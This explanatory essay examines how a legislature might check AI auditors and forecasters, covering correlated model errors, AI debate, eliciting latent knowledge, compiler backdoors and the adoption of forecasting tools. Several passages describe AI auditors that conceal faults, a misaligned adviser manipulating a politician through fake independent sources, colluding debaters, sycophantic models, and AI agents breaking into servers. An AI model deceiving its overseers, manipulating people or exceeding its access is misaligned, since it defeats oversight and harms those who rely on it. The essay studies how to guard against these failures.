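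Alston concluded that such an argument can still justify a belief, as long as people may trust their senses without first proving them reliable. If they needed a proof first, they would have to justify that proof too, and so on without end. But the argument can't persuade someone who really doubts perception, because that person will also doubt the premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites a comparison by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought it ridiculous to judge a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest, since a dishonest man would also say yes.

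The legislature hired the auditor because it already suspects advanced AI, which puts it in the doubter's position. According to one account in the encyclopedia, a reason to distrust a source is a reason to doubt everything it reports, so the source's own reports can't remove the distrust.

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published an example about a driver, Roxanne, who neither doubts her car's fuel gauge nor knows whether it works. Whenever it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many days of this, she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record. Her method, which philosophers call bootstrapping, seems clearly illegitimate even if the gauge happens to work.

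Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, offers an explanation of what is wrong. Roxanne knows beforehand that her method might support the gauge but can never count against it, and a test that can't undermine a claim can't support it either. Probability theory gives the same answer:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of this result if the gauge works ÷ chance of this result if it doesn't)

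Roxanne will report a match whether or not the gauge works, so the ratio is 1 and the odds that it works stay the same. Suppose she instead used a dipstick that agrees with a working gauge 95 percent of the time and with a broken one 25 percent of the time. Each match would multiply the odds by 3.8. If she began with even odds, three independent matches would make her about 98 percent sure that the gauge works.

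An AI auditor that approves its own answers after inspecting them is like Roxanne checking her fuel gauge against its own readings. But people can often check the auditor independently, as Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability draws on the source itself. Perception is probably basic, but an AI auditor isn't as long as people can read the logs, question the engineers or wait to see what happens. It could become basic on subjects where only AI systems understand the evidence.

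### What a doubtful auditor's report is worth

A tool doesn't have to be fully reliable to provide evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a company's system has a hidden fault. An honest auditor would find 60 percent of such faults and falsely flag 5 percent of sound systems. A compromised auditor would always report finding nothing.

| Assumption about the auditor | Chance of a fault after "nothing found" | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
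|---|---|---|
| Certainly honest | 4.5% | 57% |
| 20% chance of being compromised, whether or not the system has a fault | 5.7% | 57% |
| Compromised whenever the system has a fault, honest otherwise | 10.5% | 0% |

In the second row, doubt about the auditor makes its reassurance somewhat less valuable but doesn't weaken its alarms, because a compromised auditor never raises one. In the third row, the auditor's reassurance is worthless, which could happen if the company built both systems from the same model and the fault came from that model.

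The legislature can therefore learn something from an auditor it doesn't fully trust, unless the auditor's failures coincide with the faults it is looking for. Alarms are especially useful if they point to a log entry that a person can read. A more cunning auditor than the one in the table might raise false alarms to discredit a rival system, and being able to read the log entry gives some protection against that too.

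### Random errors, blind spots and deception

An auditor may miss a fault because of a random error, such as misreading one line of a long log. It may also have a blind spot, a kind of fault it never recognizes. Or it may see the fault and conceal it. These failures call for different remedies:

| Why the auditor misses the fault | Running it again | Adding other AI auditors | Testing it on known faults |
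|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Helps | Helps | Shows how often it errs |
| Blind spot | Doesn't help | Helps if the others don't share it | Helps if the test includes that kind of fault |
| Deception | Probably doesn't help | Helps if another auditor is honest and sees the evidence | May not help if the auditor recognizes the test |

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, describes how deception might look to a busy politician. An AI adviser that has been right many times tries to make the politician distrust a longtime human adviser. The chief of staff mentions that the human adviser has often been absent, a think tank report criticizes his record, and angry letters arrive from voters. These sources seem independent to the politician, but they all trace back to the same AI. When the politician asks for evidence on the other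 side, the AI supplies the weakest arguments it can find.

The essay is a thought experiment that deliberately assumes the worst about the AI, but it identifies a weakness in track records. A deceptive adviser has a reason to be accurate until a lie becomes worth telling, so 99 correct answers on minor questions are weak evidence about its answer to the hundredth, when it has something to gain. A track record is much better evidence about random errors and most blind spots, because they also show up on minor questions.

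### How correlated errors add up

People usually compensate for an unreliable checker by using several. If three checkers each miss 10 percent of faults and their errors are independent, all three miss the same fault in 0.1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Suppose three checkers each miss 10 percent of faults, and half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share. The blind spot hides 5 percent of faults from all three, and each checker independently misses about 5.3 percent of the rest. The chance that all three miss a fault is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5 percent, which is 50 times the 0.1 percent chance if all their errors were independent.

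| Number of checkers | All miss the fault, independent errors | All miss the fault, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

Adding more checkers after the second hardly helps. The legislature would do better to find one checker without the shared blind spot, even a mediocre one. A human expert who misses a random 40 percent of the faults would reduce the 5 percent to 2 percent.

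Researchers often summarize the effect of shared errors as an effective number of checkers, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten checkers provide about as much statistical information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more checkers can never raise that figure above two.

But the legislature can't work out how often all the checkers fail from the correlation between pairs of them, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* For example, suppose three checkers examine 1,000 faults, each misses 100, and every pair has 30 misses in common. If those 30 are the same for every pair, all three checkers miss 30 faults. If each pair shares a different 30, every fault is caught by at least one checker. The pairwise correlation is about 0.22 in both cases.

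The best way to combine the checkers also differs. In the second case, a majority vote would miss 90 faults, because two of the three checkers miss each of them. Investigating every report from any checker would catch every fault but produce more false alarms.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies. The comparison with random guessing somewhat exaggerates the problem, since independent test-takers can also choose the same tempting wrong answer.

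*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two models agree beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model rated 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

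An auditor that resembles the system it audits may therefore be too lenient without intending to deceive. Goel and colleagues caution that they showed a correlation, not a cause, and that they measured similarity with multiple-choice questions.

Newer models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. On one dataset the three were 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula above, they are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. In a wider comparison, judges from different companies were about as correlated with each other as three Gemini models from Google were.

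Pairing one of the strong models with a small open-weight model lowered the correlation to 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and in a majority vote a mixed panel of 11 did slightly worse than the three strong models alone (91.5 percent against 93.3). On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3 percent.

Other studies counted how often every model failed on the same item. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes came from seeing a contradiction where there was none. Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. An estimate based on the models' pairwise correlations would have been less than half that rate. With only 17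 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent.

The pattern extends to practical subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 98.4 percent of its questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives as typical for human forecasters.

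Shared training text is an obvious explanation, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that badly written questions or mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern. The pattern also has exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although a group of other models averaged 0.90.

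None of these studies measured how often models miss the same signs of misalignment. But they show that the legislature can't assume auditors are independent just because different companies built them.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge, usually a person, decides who wins. In the legislature's case, one AI would argue that the logs show a hidden fault and the other that they don't. Each would point to the passages that matter most, so the judge wouldn't have to read all the logs. The judge doesn't need to trust either AI, but does need to trust that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

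Early results were encouraging when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue over the answers to questions about a story that the debaters could quote but the judges couldn't read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 percent and AI judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 percent. Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tested more kinds of tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate worked better than a single AI adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. But when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

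In these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answer and assigned the debaters to opposite sides. If both debaters have the same blind spot, neither will point out a fault that falls within it. If they want the same outcome, they could stage a disagreement and let the wrong side win. Beth Barnes and Christiano described a third difficulty in 2020, in which a dishonest debater gives an argument so long and complicated that the honest one can't find the mistake, despite knowing the argument is wrong.

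*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that officials who can't follow a debate between two AI systems might distrust both, start trusting one far too much, or dismiss an exposed lie as an ordinary mistake.

### Eliciting what a model knows

Another proposal is to find out what a model represents internally, regardless of what it tells people. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated the problem in 2021 with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have internally represented the theft, while the people watching the screen see nothing wrong.

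Engineers could train a reporting program to answer questions about the diamond by using the AI's internal state, but they can reward correct answers only when they know what happened. In those cases, a program that reports what the AI knows gives the same answers as one that reports what a human observer would believe, so both earn the same reward. Their answers differ only when the AI has deceived the observer, which is when the engineers most need the program that reports what the AI knows.

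Burns and colleagues (2022) searched language models' internal activity for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Their method did not need people to label the correct answers, and it was about 4 percentage points more accurate, on average, than asking the models directly. But Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that features other than truth can fit the same pattern, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt.

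Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A simple program that read the models' internal activity, and was trained only on prompts without that name, could still identify the right answers, recovering 89 percent of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful conditions. This is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But the researchers had trained the models to give wrong answers and could check the program's results, which nobody could do with a model that had learned to hide its knowledge in an unfamiliar way.

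Elicitation could expose an auditor model that is hiding a fault it detected, but it can't uncover a fault the model never detected.

### The compiler that vouches for itself

Software engineers faced a similar circular problem long before language models. A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that computers run. In a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson explained how a malicious compiler could insert a backdoor, or secret way in, when it compiled a login program. It could also insert the malicious code into every new version of itself that it compiled. An inspector who read all the source code, including the compiler's, would find nothing wrong.

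David A. Wheeler described a defense in 2005, which he called diverse double-compiling:

1. Take the source code of the suspect compiler and translate it with a second, independent compiler. The result is a new compiler whose machine code looks different but which should behave as the source code specifies.
2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the outcome, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler. If they match, the suspect contains nothing that isn't in its source code.

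The second compiler can be slow and full of unrelated bugs, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden attack. Wheeler's method therefore shows that people can check a suspect tool without first finding a perfect one, which is good evidence that this kind of circularity isn't always hopeless.

Wheeler's method relies on two things that AI auditors lack. Compiler builders can make a compiler translate the same code identically every time, so any difference needs an explanation, while two honest AI auditors will often disagree. A compiler also has readable source code that shows what it should do, but nobody has a readable specification of what an AI auditor should conclude about a new system. The measurements above also suggest that a second language model is less independent than a compiler written by other people. The legislature can still choose checkers that are unlikely to share a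 hidden fault, but this won't give it the near-proof that Wheeler's method provides for compilers.

### Anchors outside AI

Some evidence about an AI system doesn't depend on another AI's judgment. Each kind has its own weaknesses, which is a reason to use several.

If an AI auditor predicts that a system will pass an outside test next month, the result will show whether the auditor was right. Comparing forecasts with what happened reveals shared mistakes even when the forecasters' errors are highly correlated.

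An electricity meter at a data center could reveal a large training run that a company's AI-written report left out. But if officials ask an AI to read and summarize the meter data, they are again relying on an AI to check an AI's report, like the person in Alston's example who needs eyes to read the photograph. A person should read at least some of the original records.

**Affected third parties.** Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Victims have their own records and little reason to excuse the AI. But they can report only the harms they notice, and an AI assistant that sorts an official's mail could bury their complaints. The legislature should give victims a way to reach a person directly.

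**Human experts on sampled cases.** Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and identify the errors they share. If all the AI auditors wrongly approve 5 percent of cases, experts who examine 60 randomly chosen approved cases have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these mistakes. Finding rarer mistakes takes a larger sample. The check works only if the experts can recognize the mistakes.

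Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought adds two checks that use AI without trusting what it says. Researchers could quiz people on a subject after they have talked to an AI about related matters. If these people systematically do worse than people who haven't talked to the AI, it may be misleading them, even if all its statements are true. Political opponents could also train their own truth-seeking AI systems and see whether their answers agree. Agreement would be hard to attribute to one side's bias, though the systems might still share an error because they were trained on some of the same text.

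### Where the anchors run out

The circularity is weakest for short-term forecasts. It is much harder to avoid for questions such as whether a novel safety argument is sound or what AI will do to society over 50 years. Forethought warns of epistemic misalignment, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. This can happen even if the tools have no hidden goals. They may simply have learned to satisfy people, like AI systems that write notes that please raters.

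Forethought gives the example of whether digital minds are conscious. A persuasive but mistaken analysis could lead people to hand the future to machines that aren't conscious, or to mistreat machines that are. No event would reveal the mistake the way an election result reveals a bad forecast.

Developers might use AI judges to train the next tools on such questions, but this creates what Forethought calls a regress problem. Somebody has to ensure that subtle errors in the first AI systems shrink rather than grow as later systems learn from them. Suppose the first judge is wrong 5 percent of the time. After ten generations, the rate falls to about 0.5 percent if each generation corrects a fifth of the errors it inherits, but rises to about 31 percent if each adds a fifth. If every judge compares its verdicts only with those of the previous one, the two processes could look equally successful.

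Human judgment could interrupt the regress, but Forethought expects it to become disproportionately expensive as AI takes over more of the research. It recommends collecting good human judgments now, since this can't be rushed later. It also suggests looking for training methods that give some independent reason to expect accuracy and studying how current tools fail.

Developers could partly avoid this circularity for long-range forecasts by training a model only on text written before, say, 2005 and scoring its forecasts for 2025. They could then check 20-year forecasts without waiting 20 years, although a method that worked for those two decades might fail when AI is changing much faster. Conceptual questions can't be tested this way because they have no comparable record of answers.

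## Whether people adopt the tools and act on what they say

Suppose a legislature has an accurate AI forecaster that nobody has biased to serve a private interest, and human experts have checked a sample of its answers. The forecaster gives a 12 percent chance that an AI company's next system will be able to break into a power company's network. The forecast will change nothing unless legislators read it, believe it, remember it when they vote and have a reason to act on it.

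Any of these four steps can fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of legislators read the forecast, 70 percent of those believe it, 60 percent of those remember it when they vote, and 30 percent of those have a reason to vote accordingly. Then only 6.3 percent of legislators act on it (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3).

| Change | Share of legislators who act on the forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3% |
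| Everyone reads it | 12.6% |
| Every reader believes it | 9.0% |
| Every believer remembers it | 10.5% |
| Everyone who remembers it has a reason to act | 21.0% |

Developers mostly work on making the tools accurate, which helps mainly by getting people to believe them. In this example, even perfect trust in the forecast would add less than three percentage points.

### How US intelligence agencies neglected their own forecasters

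In 2010, the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded for points instead of money. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. But one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market, and its funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, tried to find out why. They took five possible explanations from earlier research and interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or a related forecasting tournament. An answer could count toward more than one explanation.

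| Possible explanation | Interviewees whose answers fit it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics: analysts gain nothing professionally by using the forecasts | 60% |
| Lack of interest: decision-makers don't find numeric probabilities useful | 56% |
| Perceived efficacy: people don't know how accurate the forecasts are | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency about how the forecasts arise | 8% |

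The order of the top three means little, since the difference between 60 and 48 percent of 25 people is only three people. The much larger gap between the top three and the other two suggests that a simpler interface or a better explanation of the method would not have saved the market.

No office had the job of putting the forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took on the market for a while, then handed it back to IARPA, the agencies' research arm, which decided that running a permanent service was not its role. Some analysts may also have feared a numerical record of their mistakes. One analyst had assumed the forecasters were bored colleagues without a real job. Another interviewee said few important foreign policy choices depend on whether an event has a 20 or 40 percent chance of happening.

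Many interviewees thought a senior "champion" could solve much of this. If an undersecretary asked to see the crowd's forecast in every report, analysts would have a professional reason to include it. One interviewee suggested that a few stories about forecasts that changed a major decision would do more to encourage adoption than any careful study of accuracy.

Samotin and colleagues found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and they point out that the interviewees described what they believe went wrong, which may not be the true cause. Since everyone they interviewed already knew about the tools, the study may also understate how many officials had never heard of them.

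Officials also had some reason to doubt crowd forecasts. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) found that the best amateurs' lead over intelligence analysts was about 10 percent when both groups' forecasts were combined by similar methods, too small to distinguish from chance. The popular figure of 30 percent came from a comparison that used a better method for the amateurs. American intelligence was also well ahead of Metaculus users in predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which the users didn't give a probability above 50 percent until mid-February 2022. Officials who ignored crowd forecasts therefore lost less accuracy than advocates claimed.

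### Accurate answers to the wrong question

Some forecasters think bureaucrats get too much of the blame when forecasts go unused. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, an essay by a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, argues that forecasting contests push people toward questions that are easy to score. For example, a contest might ask whether North Korea will launch a missile that flies more than 900 miles before a certain date, when an official wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do. FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence* similarly criticizes IARPA's tournaments for favoring questions that were easy to write and resolve over ones that were relevant to policy.

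A contest also can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought to ask about. Officials often want an explanation more than a number. IFP quotes an account of the COVID-19 pandemic in which Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the British prime minister, found probabilities less useful than explanations of how the virus was likely to spread.

The essay came from someone at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, who was developing a rival product that combines forecasts with written explanations. The criticism is still persuasive because it explains why even enthusiastic managers have abandoned internal contests. However, it applies only partly to AI forecasters. Two of the essay's other objections are that contests cost at least six figures and that few employees enjoy forecasting, but an AI forecaster doesn't need prizes or willing players. It can also answer 50 related questions in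 the time a human panel would need for two, although somebody still has to know which questions would affect the decision.

A question like "Will an AI system complete this simulated attack by 31 December?" is easy to score, but members of the legislature would rather know whether a testing law would prevent real attacks. Answering that requires the kind of causal forecast that AI systems still handle badly. The essay does recommend contests when people have strong reasons to lie or are too emotional to judge well, because contests expose those who are often wrong. This may apply to AI companies' claims about the safety of their own products.

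### The British and Czech trials

The British government started a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that officials from 41 departments and several allied countries had joined within about a year. By November 2021 they had made 19,000 forecasts. The platform ranks people by accuracy but offers no prizes. It had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, when it began comparing answers with an American program on a shared set of questions (INFER, 2023). In August 2024, the Cabinet Office was looking for a supplier of crowd-forecasting software (Cabinet Office, 2024).

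Ciocca and colleagues suggest Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States. It shows that civil servants will make forecasts voluntarily. But the number of forecasts is no evidence that any minister changed a decision because of one, since the American market had far more forecasts and hardly any influence.

Ciocca and colleagues also found that officials preferred percentages to words. When asked what probability "moderately likely" meant, most gave figures between 50 and 75 percent. The preference for percentages is some evidence against the claim that decision-makers have no interest in numbers. They may want precise numbers in the reports they already read but not want to consult a separate platform.

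A Czech trial came closer to measuring influence. Between October 2022 and March 2023, Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, worked with 16 institutions, most of them public, to write 54 questions about their own work. An average of 72 forecasters could answer them, and the median forecaster made 18 predictions. The institutions received reports with the forecasts and the reasons behind them, and a handful acted on the reports. For example, the forecasts informed work on debt relief, and Slovakia's finance ministry used them to check its own view of unlikely economic scenarios. Other institutions said they had used the results, but the organizers saw no evidence of it.

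The trial began with officials' own questions and included workshops and follow-up meetings, so its modest result is more discouraging than the failure of a platform that nobody had adapted to its users. Officials usually had too little reason to act on a forecast that was generally useful or that supported an argument they were already making. The organizers had better results when a forecast fed into a decision or analysis already under way. However, the organizers evaluated their own project, and policy often takes longer to change than the six months the trial lasted.

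### What people want from the news

Voters and readers don't have to justify their decisions in a report, so they may have even less reason to look for accurate information. In *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021) offered American Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan, with or without fact-checking. When the stories came from a source on the readers' own side, fact-checking did little to raise overall demand, although readers thought it made the newsletter more accurate. Demand rose among moderate Democrats and fell among those with strong views.

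An earlier version of the work, *The Demand for Fact-Checking*, had more than 8,000 American respondents and found the same pattern. It also found that fact-checking raised demand for the newsletter among all groups when its stories came from a source on the other side. People may therefore value fact-checking mainly as protection against their opponents.

*Do People Value More Informative News?* (2019) surveyed about 15,000 Americans and found that telling people a news outlet had made false claims did not reduce their demand for its news. This makes the high-honesty equilibrium seem less likely, because lying stops being worthwhile only if the audience minds. But the experiments measured interest in a newsletter, and people might care more about accuracy when a mistake would cost them money or damage their health.

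Readers' politics also seems to affect which fact-checkers they accept. Reactions to Grok's fact-checks split by party, and right-leaning raters on X responded less favorably to AI-written notes. An accurate checker with a partisan reputation may therefore inform mainly people who already agree with its owner.

### Why agreeable chatbots are popular

People say that they want truthful AI, but they don't always enjoy using it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model several sets of instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy above agreement, the default version had no special instructions, and the most flattering version put agreement above accuracy. (A milder flattering version also took part in the user studies.)

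| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate after the user pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Most flattering | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it to improve an email. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default one, although it was more accurate. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails.

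Other studies also found that people prefer agreeable AI. Users rated the quality of agreeable answers about 9 percent higher in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI without being told which was which. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

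These conversations were about personal problems, where people reasonably want some sympathy, and nearly half of the participants chose one of the less agreeable versions. In the study by Naveed and Fain, the objective version differed from the others in manner as well as accuracy, so a more tactful one might have been rated higher. But a company that trains its assistant on users' approval has a clear incentive to make it agree with them.

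### A market for rationalizations

"The Marketplace of Rationalizations" (2022), by the philosopher Dan Williams, offers an explanation for weak demand. People often want to hold a belief for reasons unrelated to its truth, for example because it shows loyalty to a group or flatters their self-image. But they can't simply decide to believe it, so they need reasons that seem respectable to themselves and others. Pundits, media outlets and politicians compete to supply these reasons, and their audiences reward them with money, attention and status.

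If this is right, many people would use epistemic tools to defend what they already think. A legislator who opposes outside tests for other reasons could ask an accurate assistant for every known case where tests caused delays. Exposing a false argument would hurt the pundit who made it, but the audience would still want an argument for the same conclusion, and AI could supply a better one within seconds.

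Other research suggests that people are more open to evidence than this account implies. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock reports experiments in which people on opposite sides of an issue changed their views in the same direction, and by similar amounts, after reading the same information. The conspiracy theory experiments also found that specific evidence can change the minds of committed believers. But people in an experiment read what the researchers give them, while Williams is mostly concerned with what they look for on their own. People who never look for a correction might therefore still accept one that appears in front of them.

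Fact-checking may also have added little to demand for the newsletter because readers who already trusted the newspaper thought a fact-checker would find little to correct. That doesn't explain why demand fell among people with strong views, who may have distrusted the fact-checkers or disliked having their side corrected. The evidence fits a mixture of motives better than a desire for comfort alone.

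### Adoption by default

Many people already ask chatbots factual questions, and not only by asking Grok about posts on X. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, some of them OpenAI staff, reports that about 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week by July 2025 and that roughly a quarter of their messages were requests for information. Many of these messages were presumably about products or recipes. Still, a legislature doesn't have to persuade citizens to install a fact-checker if they already have a general assistant that can check facts.

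The spread of chatbots weakens the objection that nobody will use epistemic tools. People adopted chatbots because they were convenient for many purposes, and can now use them to check claims. Weak demand for accuracy is also less of an obstacle if the default product is accurate, because users don't have to ask for accuracy or pay extra for it.

But when people adopt a tool because it is the default, its faults spread too. The default model in the study by Naveed and Fain agreed with users' stated views 72 percent of the time and often gave up correct answers under pressure. Someone who disputes its correct first answer may end up with a false belief and think a knowledgeable assistant has confirmed it. Small changes by a few developers, such as training their assistants to keep an answer unless the user offers new evidence, could therefore matter more than a large campaign to promote specialized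 tools.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

People who use a tool may trust it too much, as some readers did when an early version of ChatGPT labeled true headlines false. Over-reliance means that people follow a tool even when they have good reason to doubt it or could have noticed its mistake.

Following an imperfect tool can still be better than ignoring it. Suppose a legislator is right about 70 percent of factual claims and an assistant is right about 90 percent. A legislator who always follows the assistant will be right 90 percent of the time. One who catches and corrects half of its mistakes, without wrongly overruling it, will be right 95 percent of the time. Compared with checking the assistant this way, always following it lowers accuracy by five percentage points and ignoring it lowers accuracy by 25. But if the assistant's owner later slants its answers on AI regulation, only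 a legislator who still checks them is likely to notice.

People can also lose the ability to check a tool's output. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the colon. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4 percent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or patients may explain part of the drop.

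In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin ran a randomized experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored about 50 percent on a later quiz, and those who worked without one scored 67 percent. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. The experiment was small and measured learning over a very short period, but it suggests that the effect on learning depends on how people use the tool.

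Longer use can also affect where people seek advice. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of an agreeable AI became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. In a separate experiment, people who had talked to the agreeable AI felt less need to discuss the problem further with anyone. If the same happens with political questions, people may stop consulting others who could have corrected the AI's mistakes.

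If people lose skill, they would be less able to catch errors that AI systems share. In the earlier example, three AI auditors missed 5 percent of faults, and adding a human expert who missed 40 percent reduced that to 2 percent. If years of relying on AI raised the expert's own miss rate to 70 percent, 3.5 percent would get through. The legislature could have some staff write down their own judgment before they see the AI's answer, and do part of the work without AI. This takes time, and a manager looking for savings may see it as waste.

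### Routes around weak demand

The most direct way to get people to use checks is to put them where people already read. Readers see a community note below a post without asking for it, and a browser could similarly show where a quotation came from. The newsletter experiments suggest how such a service might win support across party lines. Each side wants its opponents' claims checked, so a platform could offer to check them if each side accepts checks on its own claims. But the platform's owner decides what appears there.

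Tool builders can also serve people who inform others. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Czech Priorities used its forecasters' estimates to build scenarios with 300,000 and 500,000 refugees, when widely circulated estimates were in the tens of thousands. It put the scenarios into a joint report with a research institute, which several ministries used to plan housing, schooling and employment programs. More than 430,000 refugees came. The ministries didn't have to visit a forecasting website or understand how scoring works. Similarly, journalists who use a database of votes and donations can pass on its benefits to their readers.

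The Swift Centre's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes the centre's competition, in which participants turned five AI-related forecasts into 29 pieces of advice for political leaders. They used a four-page template modeled on the papers that officials write. The organizer reasons that an official may have 15 minutes to read a paper and 48 hours to make a recommendation, so a finished proposal is more useful than a long report about risks. The competition shows that people can write such papers, but it hasn't yet shown that leaders follow them.

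Institutions can also tie decisions to forecasts in advance. For example, a rule could require the regulator to order outside tests when the forecast probability exceeds a set level. A milder rule would let the regulator refuse but require it to publish its reasons within 30 days. Samotin and colleagues asked their interviewees about a similar proposal, which would require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Sixty percent were in favor, while opponents feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality.

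Such a rule helps people remember the forecast, and it gives officials a reason to act even if they have no interest in probabilities. It also gives companies a reason to manipulate the forecast or the wording of the question. The legislature can reduce that danger by using several forecasters and having someone independent choose the questions. But the legislature must first pass the rule, which requires enough members to already care about the problem.

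These arrangements can end when a champion leaves office or a new minister sets other priorities. A department can also close a tool even when nobody has found anything wrong with its answers. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* reports that a British department closed several AI tools launched in January 2025, including one for searching parliamentary debates and one that helped civil servants prepare briefings, because it wanted to concentrate on replacing outdated computer systems.

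### The warnings of autumn 2026

Finnveden assumes that hardly anyone wants an AI disaster, so people who understood the danger would act to prevent it. The events of autumn 2026 are a rough test of this. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Governments already knew about the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

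President Trump first responded that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing.

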